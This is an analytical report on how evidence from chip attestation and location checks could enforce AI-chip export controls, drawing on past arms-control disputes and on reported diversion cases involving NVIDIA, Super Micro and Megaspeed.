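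Signing the readings also didn't fully settle the host's fear of spying. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) showed that a signature can carry a hidden message. In the simplest case, the signer secretly has two signing keys, and the same public key accepts signatures from both. An accomplice who knows both keys reads a signature from one as 0 and from the other as 1. Some signature methods require a fresh random number each time, which the signer can replace with a hidden message of the same length as the open one. The host would see a correct reading with a valid signature and have no practical way to find the hidden message. The worry therefore has a technical basis, though a government that bans chip reports on security grounds may still be using it as an excuse.

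Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations in the monitoring network of the later Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution*, the treaty's organisation gathers seismic and radionuclide data and shares them with member states. A member that doubts an American account of a tremor can therefore look at the readings itself.

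### How to make chip reports harder to dismiss

Chip attestation today resembles the Sandia scheme before its last step. The signature can convince the rule-setter, but one side controls the keys.

Location evidence has an extra weakness. A seismometer measures the tremor and signs the reading, but the server that pings a chip, not the chip itself, measures the delay. Three signatures inside the chip would therefore not show that an American server had recorded the right delay. Brazil could solve this by timing the chip from its own server. It would have to start before any accusation, because the operator would probably disconnect the chip afterwards. Several governments could run their own servers without the host's consent, but there is no such intergovernmental network for AI chips.

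The other options concern the keys, the records and the equipment.

Officials from several countries could watch a company put keys into its chips, and each country could add its own signature to the certificates. This would answer the charge that the company had made up a chip that does not exist. The company could still keep a secret copy of the key, since witnesses to the procedure may not know everything the machines store. Witnessing would also do little for chips already in use, whose certificates the company issued alone. No AI chip on sale is known to have such jointly signed certificates.

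In a public append-only log, those in charge can add entries, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. Each published state of the log includes a hash that depends on all the earlier entries, so a reader who saved last month's hash can detect any later change to the older entries. Publishing the reports themselves would reveal where customers keep their chips, so the rule-setter could instead publish a hash of each report and release the report if a dispute arose.

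With such a log, the Americans could answer the charge that they wrote the evidence to suit a quarrel. If the hash of a reply entered the log in March and the quarrel began in November, they would have to have forged the reply by March. The log can't show that the reply was genuine, however. The log's operator might also show different versions to different readers, so governments would need to compare their copies. Web browsers already rely on public logs to catch improperly issued website certificates. NVIDIA's description of Fleet Intelligence doesn't include a public log.

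If the host keeps a copy of everything that leaves the data centre, it can check that the reports contain only what the parties agreed, though it may miss a message hidden in a signature. Fleet Intelligence partly allows this, since customers can save sample output on their own machines and read the source code of the program that collects the data. Copies also help an honest host challenge a report that the rule-setter invented later. But a dishonest host can delete a genuine report and claim that it never existed, so a third government such as Brazil's should give little weight to a missing copy. Both sides could prevent this by signing a hash of each day's reports while they still agree on them.

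*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a data centre's traffic. Devices on every cable in and out would compute hashes of the data. The host would keep the data, and the verifier would receive only the hashes. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, would let the host check everything sent to the verifier. The host and verifier would jointly generate the random numbers that network traffic needs, so that neither could hide messages in them.

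The verifier could later pick records at random and require the host to submit the matching data to a secure facility. If the host had misreported a fraction *p* of the records, *k* random checks would catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 0.1% of records false, 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of detection. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, though they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The site would also need physical monitoring to ensure that no cable bypasses the device. A host that refuses inspectors is unlikely to accept that, so the design suits a treaty partner better than a state sheltering smuggled chips.

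Brazil could run open-source checking software on its own computers instead of accepting a pass or fail from an American server. This would answer the charge that the checking service is rigged, and it is the closest to ready of the options here. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists Project Veraison, a set of open-source components for verifying attestations that began at the chip designer Arm and now belongs to a consortium under the Linux Foundation. But even a correct program gives a wrong answer if NVIDIA supplies a false reference value or has kept a copy of the key.

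A government that trusts neither side may still suspect the chip itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers three ways to reduce that suspicion. Rival states could examine an existing security component, design a new one together, or each supply a component that does the same job. The first two options could start from open-source security hardware projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Publishing a design may not be enough to reassure a suspicious state, because people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards. A joint design process would force each side to justify its choices.

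Even a flawless design doesn't prove that the factory built it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues (2026), which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors test about one finished device in every thousand, chosen at random. If someone had doctored a thousand devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one. With a hundred doctored devices, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling therefore protects much better against large-scale cheating than against a few forged reports, which might be enough to frame a government.

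Duplicate components come closest to Simmons's scheme. Each bloc would make a security processor, both processors would sit beside the AI chip, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A country outside both blocs could trust the result if it believed the blocs weren't colluding. The parts would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, perhaps one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie hope that duplication would only raise the security overhead from roughly 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. This is a proposal for future hardware, and the host would have to help build it.

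Public logs and independent servers look like the best investments for now. They need no new chips and no permission from the host, although the manufacturer could still have kept a key. The rule-setter would also have to accept that other governments might contradict it. A host that had declined to supply its own signing device would find it somewhat harder to complain later that the Americans controlled all the keys.

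### Evidence from outside the chip

People can still disagree about what authentic data mean. From 1982 to 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated how to verify two earlier treaties on nuclear testing. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw in seismic verification. Better signatures on the data would not have settled that dispute. Brazil might likewise accept that a chip sent a reply and still doubt that the reply's delay proves a breach.

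Evidence from a separate source helps with both problems, because a forger would have to fake that too. Suppose, with invented figures, that Brazil initially sees a 10% chance that the chips are in the accused country. It assumes the Americans would certainly have a report if the chips were there, and would have a 20% chance of producing a false one if they weren't. The report raises Brazil's estimate to 36%. A Brazilian freight company then finds a record of the crates. Brazil thinks such a record would turn up half the time if the chips had gone there and 5% of the time if they hadn't, so its estimate rises to 85%. This second increase depends on the record being independent of the report. A record from an American intelligence agency would add much less, because the Americans could have forged both.

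Commercial records can already account for many chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, Epoch located facilities holding only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

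Satellite images are persuasive because a third government can now obtain its own. In the 1970s France tried to give international organisations good satellite imagery, but the proposal failed for lack of American and Soviet support, according to the Arms Control Association. Commercial images are now widely available, but they would not help much with the opening example. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A thousand such chips would draw about one megawatt and could sit in an ordinary-looking building. The host may also hide the cooling equipment that would identify the building as a data centre. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes arms-control treaties whose parties promised not to use deliberate concealment to obstruct each other's monitoring, but a country that has merely received smuggled chips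 has made no such promise.

People can supply information that the images don't show. A warehouse worker may know who took delivery, and an engineer may know what the chips are running. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but uncertain in effect, because much depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Intelligence agencies can work without the host's consent, but other governments find their evidence harder to verify. A witness whom Brazilian officials can question in person may therefore persuade Brazil more than a better-informed source whom the Americans refuse to identify.

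A licensed buyer that still has the chip also has a good way to answer a false report. It can invite Brazilian officials to its data centre to send the chip a fresh challenge and watch it sign the reply. If a second reply signed with the same key arrived from the neighbouring country at that moment, Brazil would know that somebody had copied the key. A buyer might refuse the visit for ordinary reasons, such as protecting its customers' data, so a refusal would not prove guilt. But a buyer that had the chip would usually gain more by showing it than by arguing about who controls the certificates.

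## How have accused governments disputed technical evidence?

A government that disputes technical evidence against it may be hiding something, or the evidence may be wrong. Both happened in three disputes over banned weapons. China used some of the same arguments against AI chips in a fourth dispute in 2025, before location checks on the chips were in general use.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces of using trichothecenes, a group of mould toxins, against Hmong villagers in Laos and Khmer Rouge soldiers in Cambodia. Haig and his successor cited refugees' accounts of about 400 attacks, samples of a yellow substance that had fallen like rain, and tests that found the toxins. Almost all the positive tests came from one laboratory, at the University of Minnesota. The Soviet Union flatly denied the charge, as Robinson, Guillemin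 and Meselson (1987) recount in *Yellow Rain*. It also gave the United Nations a different explanation, that American defoliants had helped toxic moulds spread during the Vietnam War.

Scientists in other countries found a much better explanation, described in *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008). In January 1982 a British government scientist examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries examined at least 100 samples and found the same in every one. American officials replied that the Soviets had added the pollen to carry the toxin into people's lungs, and one intelligence analyst called the result a "very clever, clever mixture". But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots had the same mix,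 even on a single leaf. Both findings would be odd if the spots came from a weapon made in a Soviet factory.

Thomas Seeley, who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, recognised the spots as bee droppings. In March 1984 Seeley, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and a Thai colleague watched a swarm, flying too high to see easily, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. Refugees who said they had witnessed attacks identified bee droppings on leaves as the poison. In 1977 Chinese scientists had published the same explanation for a similar scare, but Western investigators did not hear of it until 1983.

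The toxin results were also hard to confirm. The Minnesota laboratory had reported 143 parts per million of one toxin in a sample from Laos, but British and US Army chemists found none in their portions of the same sample. The Army laboratory found no trichothecenes in any of the 251 environmental samples it tested. The Minnesota laboratory had previously handled large quantities of the same toxins, so traces may have contaminated its tests. A 1987 report from the Army's medical intelligence centre listed positive results for 24 of 146 people tested as controls, or 16%. Nearly 40% of samples from alleged victims were positive, only about two and a half times the rate among controls.

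The United States also had contrary evidence that it didn't publish. From 1983 to 1986 a joint team from the State and Defense Departments interviewed refugees again and checked their accounts against those of neighbours. One man who had claimed to see attacks "with his own eyes" admitted that he had only heard about them. The team reported to Washington that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support any conclusion. Meselson and Robinson learned of this only from telegrams released under the Freedom of Information Act.

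In 1982 the United Nations' expert group could not call the American accusations about yellow rain proven, but it would not dismiss the circumstantial evidence. ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021), from an oral-history archive of American diplomats, overstates this conclusion when it says that the United Nations found the accusations false. The United States repeated them in its compliance reports until at least 1987 and has never withdrawn them. Meselson was a party to the dispute, but much of the evidence against the American case came from American and allied government laboratories.

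### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* says that American officials first raised concerns about a new Russian cruise missile in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014. They did not publicly name the missile until November 2017, when a White House official identified it in a speech as the 9M729, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*, which also records Russia's denial.

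According to the State Department's 2017 compliance report, the United States had privately given Russia much more information than it made public, including the names of companies involved and the coordinates of tests. The secrecy therefore mostly affected everyone else, who had to decide whether to believe the American accusation or the Russian denial.

In November 2018, Daniel Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, explained how Russia had violated the INF Treaty (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*). Russia had first tested a missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 km, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land. It had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 km. Either test could pass as lawful, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden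 range. Outsiders could accept this only if they believed that both tests used the same missile, and the proof of that was secret.

Russia had long claimed not to know which missile the Americans meant. In November 2018 it admitted that the 9M729 existed and that Russia had tested it, but said the missile complied with the treaty. The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) reports that Russia also accused the United States of inventing the charge to learn more about Russian missiles. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) summarises Russia's own accusations that American armed drones, target missiles and land-based launchers in Europe broke the treaty.

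In January 2019 the Russian army invited foreign officers and journalists to see a launch tube for the missile and said the missile's range was 480 km. The United States and its main allies did not attend. They would have learned little about the range, because nobody can tell from a closed tube how much fuel a missile carries.

At their July 2018 summit, the NATO allies said that, as Russia had given no credible answer, the most plausible assessment was that it was violating the INF Treaty. In November the Dutch government said it could independently confirm that Russia had developed the missile. In December NATO's foreign ministers declared that they "strongly support" the American finding (quoted in Heritage Foundation, *U.S. Declares Russia in Violation of Nuclear-Missile Treaty, Threatens Pullout*). But President Trump had already announced in October that he would end the treaty (Reif,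 2018, *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty*), so the allies were partly showing unity behind a decision they could not change.

The treaty ended in August 2019, and Russia kept the missile. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing it at Ukraine, and Reuters reported that one had flown more than 1,200 km. If that distance is correct, the Americans were right about the range.

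### Chemical weapons in Syria

International investigators examined the evidence in Syria, so the accused government could not simply say that its accuser had judged its own evidence. On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty banning such weapons, confirmed the use of sarin but had no mandate to say who used it. That task belonged to the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a joint UN-OPCW team. The Security Council, including Russia, had voted unanimously to create it in 2015.

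In October 2017, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism held the Syrian government responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Part of the evidence was that impurities in the sarin matched samples of a main ingredient from Syria's own stockpile. The OPCW had obtained those samples after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile. A rule-setter could similarly record chips' identities and normal reply times while the host still allows it, then use those records as a reference in later investigations.

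After the sarin release at Khan Shaykhun, Syria denied having any chemical weapons. Russia first said that Syrian aircraft had hit a rebel store of toxic munitions, and later that someone had probably set off a sarin device on the ground. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because only the first attributes the release to an air strike. Russia also criticized the investigators for not visiting the town, which they had judged too dangerous, and for relying on samples collected by others. Those were real weaknesses, but samples provided by the Syrian government also contained sarin.

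Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate two days before the report came out. Two more Russian vetoes in November ended the mechanism. In June 2018 other states took the matter to the OPCW, where no country has a veto, and its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. In April 2021 they voted to suspend Syria's voting rights by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions.

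In March 2019, OPCW investigators concluded that an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018 had probably involved chlorine. A leaked document then showed that an OPCW engineer thought the two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Russia cited the leak as proof that the OPCW had suppressed evidence. An OPCW inquiry rejected the criticism, and in January 2023 a new OPCW team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. The leak would probably have done less damage if the OPCW had published the engineer's view in 2019, along with its reasons for rejecting it.

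The governments that used force did not wait for any of these findings. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack. It struck Syria again, with Britain and France, a week after the Douma attack, before OPCW inspectors had reached the site.

### China's accusation against the H20

In the chip case, the accused was NVIDIA, the maker of the instrument. NVIDIA designed the H20 chip to comply with American limits on exports to China, and in July 2025 the Trump administration allowed it to resume sales there. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned the company about two weeks later, on 31 July. The regulator wanted NVIDIA to explain the risk of "backdoors", hidden means for an outsider to track or control the chips.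 Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice and points out that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

When the CAC questioned NVIDIA about a possible backdoor in the H20 chip, it relied on American statements, according to TRT World (2025). US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. The regulator published no test, sample or suspicious code as evidence of a backdoor, but asked NVIDIA to submit materials in its own defence.

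NVIDIA denied that its chips gave anyone remote access or control. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and distinguishes such hardware from optional software that the user controls. This distinction is harder to defend now than it was in 2025, because since November 2026 NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software has no longer been optional for a whole class of foreign customers. When NVIDIA announced that requirement, it also created a team, led by a vice president for global intelligence, that will work with the American intelligence community. None of this amounts to a backdoor, but Chinese officials could cite it to support a claim that one exists.

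The denial did not reassure Beijing, which by mid-August had sent notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Trivium China's *Beijing pressures firms over Nvidia's H20 chip* (2025) reports that the CAC told more than a dozen technology firms to halt purchases. The firms under pressure included ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to IBTimes UK's *Inside Nvidia–China Fallout* (2025). NVIDIA's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

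Fear of tracking may not explain much of that fall. NVIDIA's finance chief blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. The Chinese government also wanted firms to buy Chinese chips, and Asia Times, citing the Financial Times, reported that officials were asking companies why they needed the H20 instead of a domestic product. Chinese buyers had to obey the regulator whether or not they believed it, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether its accusation persuaded them.

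### Ways to dispute chip evidence

The first five objections below come up repeatedly in these cases. The sixth is more specific to export controls.

| Objection | An earlier use | How well chip evidence withstands it |
|---|---|---|
| It did not happen | Syria denied having chemical weapons | Well if a chip sent a fast signed reply, poorly if it went silent |
| The instrument is unreliable | Russia attacked the sampling in Syria | Well against a claim of honest error, less well against a claim of forgery |
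| The accuser is spying | Russia said the 9M729 charge was a way to learn its secrets | Poorly |
| Something else explains it | Russia blamed a rebel weapons store | Well on where the chip is, poorly on who put it there |
| The forum is illegitimate | Russia ended the joint mechanism | Poorly, since no international forum for chips exists |
| The rule does not bind us | China calls US export rules coercion | Not at all |

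A flat denial is risky when the accuser can repeat the measurement. The yellow rain investigators could not rerun an attack, and nobody outside Russia could order another missile test, but a rule-setter can send a chip a new challenge every hour until the operator disconnects it. A government that has called the first reply a fluke then has to explain the next fifty, and disconnecting the chip just after an accusation would look suspicious. A staged display would also be easier to judge than the launch tube Russia put on show, because witnesses could send challenges to a particular chip themselves.

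The yellow rain case suggests answering attacks on the instrument by testing it where the correct result is already known. The Americans had controls in the 1980s, but they published too little about them for outsiders to see the problem. A rule-setter could time thousands of chips whose locations other governments had confirmed, and count how often the system wrongly placed one outside its licensed country. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*, so 3,000 tests without an error would be good evidence that the rate is under 0.1%. Such tests cannot rule out deliberate forgery.

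Chip evidence is most vulnerable to the accusation of spying, because the chip that sends the reports also processes the host's own data. A seismic station, by contrast, sits in a borehole that both governments know about. A host can make the accusation without any violation having occurred, as China did in response to American proposals. A host that makes it first can present a later ban on reports as ordinary security policy. The rule-setter can reduce the risk by collecting little data and letting the host read every report. Keeping intelligence staff away from the system would also help, which makes NVIDIA's new team an awkward addition.

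In the yellow rain dispute, disease, battle injuries and bees could each explain some of the evidence, but a fast reply from a chip in the wrong country leaves the accused government few other explanations for the chip's location. The government can still blame a private smuggler for bringing it there.

The biggest difference between chips and the weapons cases is that China never agreed to obey American export controls. The Soviet Union, Russia and Syria had all joined treaties against the weapons in question, so they had to deny the facts. China's foreign ministry has mostly not denied recent reports about chips when asked about them. In November 2026, when asked about a Chinese university that had reportedly bought NVIDIA's H200 chips despite the controls, the spokesperson answered "not aware of the specific situation" and objected to American suppression of Chinese institutions (Global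 Times, 2026, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*). Asked about an American investigation into a Singapore company accused of diverting NVIDIA chips to China, the ministry said that China's position on American chips was consistent (王 and 朱, 2026, *外交部回应美国政府调查涉英伟达芯片一事*). When a report claimed that 600,000 advanced NVIDIA chips were waiting in Hong Kong for delivery to the mainland, the ministry referred the question to other departments (孟, 2026, *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应*).

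Better evidence would not change answers like these. It would matter more in a country such as Singapore, whose own law may forbid false customs declarations, or under a treaty the host country had signed.

### Whose minds did the denials change?

In the weapons cases, there is little sign that denials made the evidence useless by persuading the governments whose response mattered or stopping them from acting. The yellow rain charge was discredited by laboratories in Britain, Canada, Australia, France and Sweden, which had their own samples and got results that did not fit it, rather than by Soviet denials. NATO endorsed the American finding on the 9M729 despite Russia's denials, and large majorities at the OPCW acted on the evidence about Syria despite Russia's vetoes. In the chip case, the denial came from a company, NVIDIA, and China restricted its chips anyway without having published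 any proof.

The denials gave the accused governments time. About five years passed between the first American complaint about the 9M729 and NATO's endorsement. Coats said that Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile by then. American secrecy probably caused as much of that delay as Russian denial did. In Syria, almost two and a half years passed between the end of the joint mechanism and the first OPCW report to name a perpetrator. A similar delay would be damaging with AI chips, because a chip can lose much of its value in that time as a better one replaces it.

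Some governments also acted without relying on published evidence. The United States left the INF Treaty based on its own intelligence, and the strikes on Syria came before the investigators' reports. Published evidence mainly influenced the countries that joined in afterwards. These disputes are also a biased sample because they are famous. If a quiet denial persuades an accuser to drop a case, few people hear of it.

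Denial may work best on governments that would rather not take sides. The 34 that abstained on Syria could call the matter disputed without believing the Syrian account. For chips, the undecided governments are likely to include those of countries where companies trade or host them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department required licences for advanced chips going to companies in five such countries, Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk of diversion to China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). If American officials now showed Brazil a timed reply and asked for its support, they would be asking a government whose companies they had just classed as a diversion risk.

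## Does chip evidence show who is responsible?

A signed reply from the wrong country identifies one chip, but by then several companies may have owned it and another may be using it. NVIDIA sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers that they sell to data centres and cloud companies, sometimes through resellers. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that there are "sources of leakages" along this path, according to the transcript in Decoding Fox News's *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026).

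To find out who is responsible, an investigator has to follow the chain from one company to the next, and the chip itself helps mostly at the start.

| Link in the chain | What the chip's report adds | What else the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The chip | A signature from its own key | Confidence that nobody has copied the key |
| First sale | An identity to look up | The manufacturer's sales records |
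| Server maker | Nothing further | Records of which chips went into which server |
| Reseller | Nothing | Invoices, customs filings, messages, witnesses |
| Data-centre operator | A rough area | Leases, power contracts, a visit |
| User | Nothing | The operator's customer accounts |
| Government | Nothing | Orders, payments, intelligence, witnesses |

The manufacturer can match a chip to its first buyer, but that buyer is usually a server maker with many customers. Tracing the chip further depends on whether each company recorded serial numbers when it sold the hardware on and told the truth.

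In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the paperwork was false from the start. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two of the server maker's executives allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers, supposedly for itself, and a shipping firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes for China. The group allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas to fool inspectors, and used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto some of them.

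Attestation would have defeated that trick, because replicas have no signing key and would have failed a challenge from an inspector who plugged in a few of them. Location reports from the real servers might also have shown that they had left Southeast Asia. But neither would have led to a co-founder of the server maker. To link the co-founder to the scheme, prosecutors cite encrypted messages about quantities, Chinese destinations and ways to hide the scheme from the manufacturer's compliance staff. Cameras also recorded the relabelling. The charges are unproven.

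A location report would have been more useful to Singapore in early 2025, when it was investigating servers shipped from there to Malaysia. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) quotes the minister, K. Shanmugam, as saying he did not know "for certain" whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination. Singapore nevertheless brought fraud-related charges against three men. Singapore Law Watch reports that one of them and the companies charged with him will contest the charges. A fraud case depends on what someone told a supplier, and a cooperative government can demand the emails that show this.

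### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, became the largest buyer of NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia. American investigators want to know whether it is really a Chinese company and whether it sent chips to China. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Chip evidence could help establish whether the chips went to China, but would be of little help in establishing whether Megaspeed is really Chinese.

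Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, 7Road sold Megaspeed to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder. In November 2023 that company sold it to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. NVIDIA made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days later. McGuire points out in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that the second sale came three weeks after the United States barred sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. If Megaspeed was in effect headquartered in China, its suppliers needed a licence for every chip, including those that never left Malaysia.

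Public evidence about Megaspeed's ties to China is thin. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that works from trade and company records, concludes only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Senator Cotton's office (2025) calls 7Road Chinese government-owned. A family member told The Straits Times, which reported that Tan was believed to be in China, that he did not live at his registered address in Singapore. NVIDIA has said that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. Even perfect location reports would not reveal such ties, because a chip in a Malaysian data centre sends the same reply whoever owns the company that bought it.

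By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 chips worth $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, although it had ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. Bloomberg found that the number of chips did not match the data centres it could identify. NVIDIA replied that its inspectors had accounted for all the chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays two later Bloomberg findings that weaken this reply. Two of the eight data-centre operators NVIDIA said it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and NVIDIA's count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through server makers was 50,000 short.

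Location checks would have been most useful here. They could have confirmed which chips were running in Malaysia, leaving investigators with fewer to look for. But NVIDIA said some of the missing hardware was in warehouses, where no location check would work. A checker also needs to know which chips to expect, and NVIDIA's records seem to have been incomplete.

Megaspeed also kept importing chips after NVIDIA had stopped selling to it. According to a joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department, Commerce asked NVIDIA in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed. The statement says that in June NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected it with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. Yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 more chips, worth about $787 million, that November. Gioino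 (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that NVIDIA told the Financial Times its "voluntary block remains in place".

Both accounts can be true, since NVIDIA's list does not bind the company's customers. McGuire suggests that the later chips may have come from Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Suppliers could sell to Aivres without a licence because the controls did not cover Chinese firms inside the United States. If the new chips had reported as soon as someone switched them on, NVIDIA could have looked up their first buyer and asked where it had sent them. This might have exposed the supply route much earlier, but it would not have proved a violation, because the United States did not put Megaspeed on its own trade blacklist until November 2026.

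The clearest public evidence of chips in China comes from a bank loan. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center*, reports that Bloomberg examined filings to Chinese regulators about a data centre linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. A company there, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged an NVIDIA rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million) and listed the rack's serial number. A public warranty database linked that number to the manufacturer, Gigabyte of Taiwan. Gigabyte says it shipped the server to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

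The loan filing named an owner and a lender, which a timed reply could not have done. A reply would have been better evidence of where the rack was, since a borrower can pledge equipment it doesn't have. If a server in Taipei had received a reply within 15 milliseconds, the rack would have been within 1,500 km of it and therefore outside Malaysia. Neither the filing nor a reply would show who took the rack to Shanghai, or that Megaspeed ever owned it. A rack of this type holds 72 chips, about 0.05% of the number Megaspeed had imported.

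On 1 December 2026 Jensen Huang told House investigators that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Representative Gregory Meeks said that Huang conceded the same day that some NVIDIA chips had been diverted there, but this does not show who diverted them. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or NVIDIA (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), though its criminal investigation of Megaspeed continues. Even the blacklisting of Megaspeed was based on a "significant risk" of diversion rather than a finding that the company had diverted chips (quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026).

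### A lawful chip with a forbidden user

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing any. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba, and American rules at the time allowed Chinese firms to rent them outside China. In November 2026 a new rule prohibited Chinese firms from renting large quantities of the chips they may not buy, closing what Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) calls a loophole.

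Suppose a Chinese customer used chips in a Malaysian data centre before the rule and kept using them for the same work afterwards. The chips' location reports would be correct throughout, although the use was lawful before the rule and might be forbidden after it. A timed reply from a chip does not show who is using it remotely from China.

The operator's account records, payments and contracts could reveal the customer. But a forbidden customer can rent through a shell company, just as a smuggler can buy through one, and operators may resell capacity to firms that rent it out again. Asked about companies that rent out NVIDIA chips, Jensen Huang told senators that their users were "not my customers" and that identifying end users was "a real problem". He is right that this is difficult, but NVIDIA could require customer records from the companies it supplies.

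Inside the United States, too, a chip's location doesn't always show who owns it. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reports that one of the companies changed its name after the United States blacklisted its Chinese parent. A chip can be in California, where its seller sent it, and still belong to a company that American officials wouldn't knowingly supply.

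### Technical, operational and strategic attribution

Investigators of computer hacking have more experience of working out who is responsible. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan (2015) argue that attribution is a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than a puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. The technical level concerns how an attack worked. The operational level concerns what the attackers did overall, including their methods and organisation. The strategic level concerns who was responsible, why, and what the answer means for a response.

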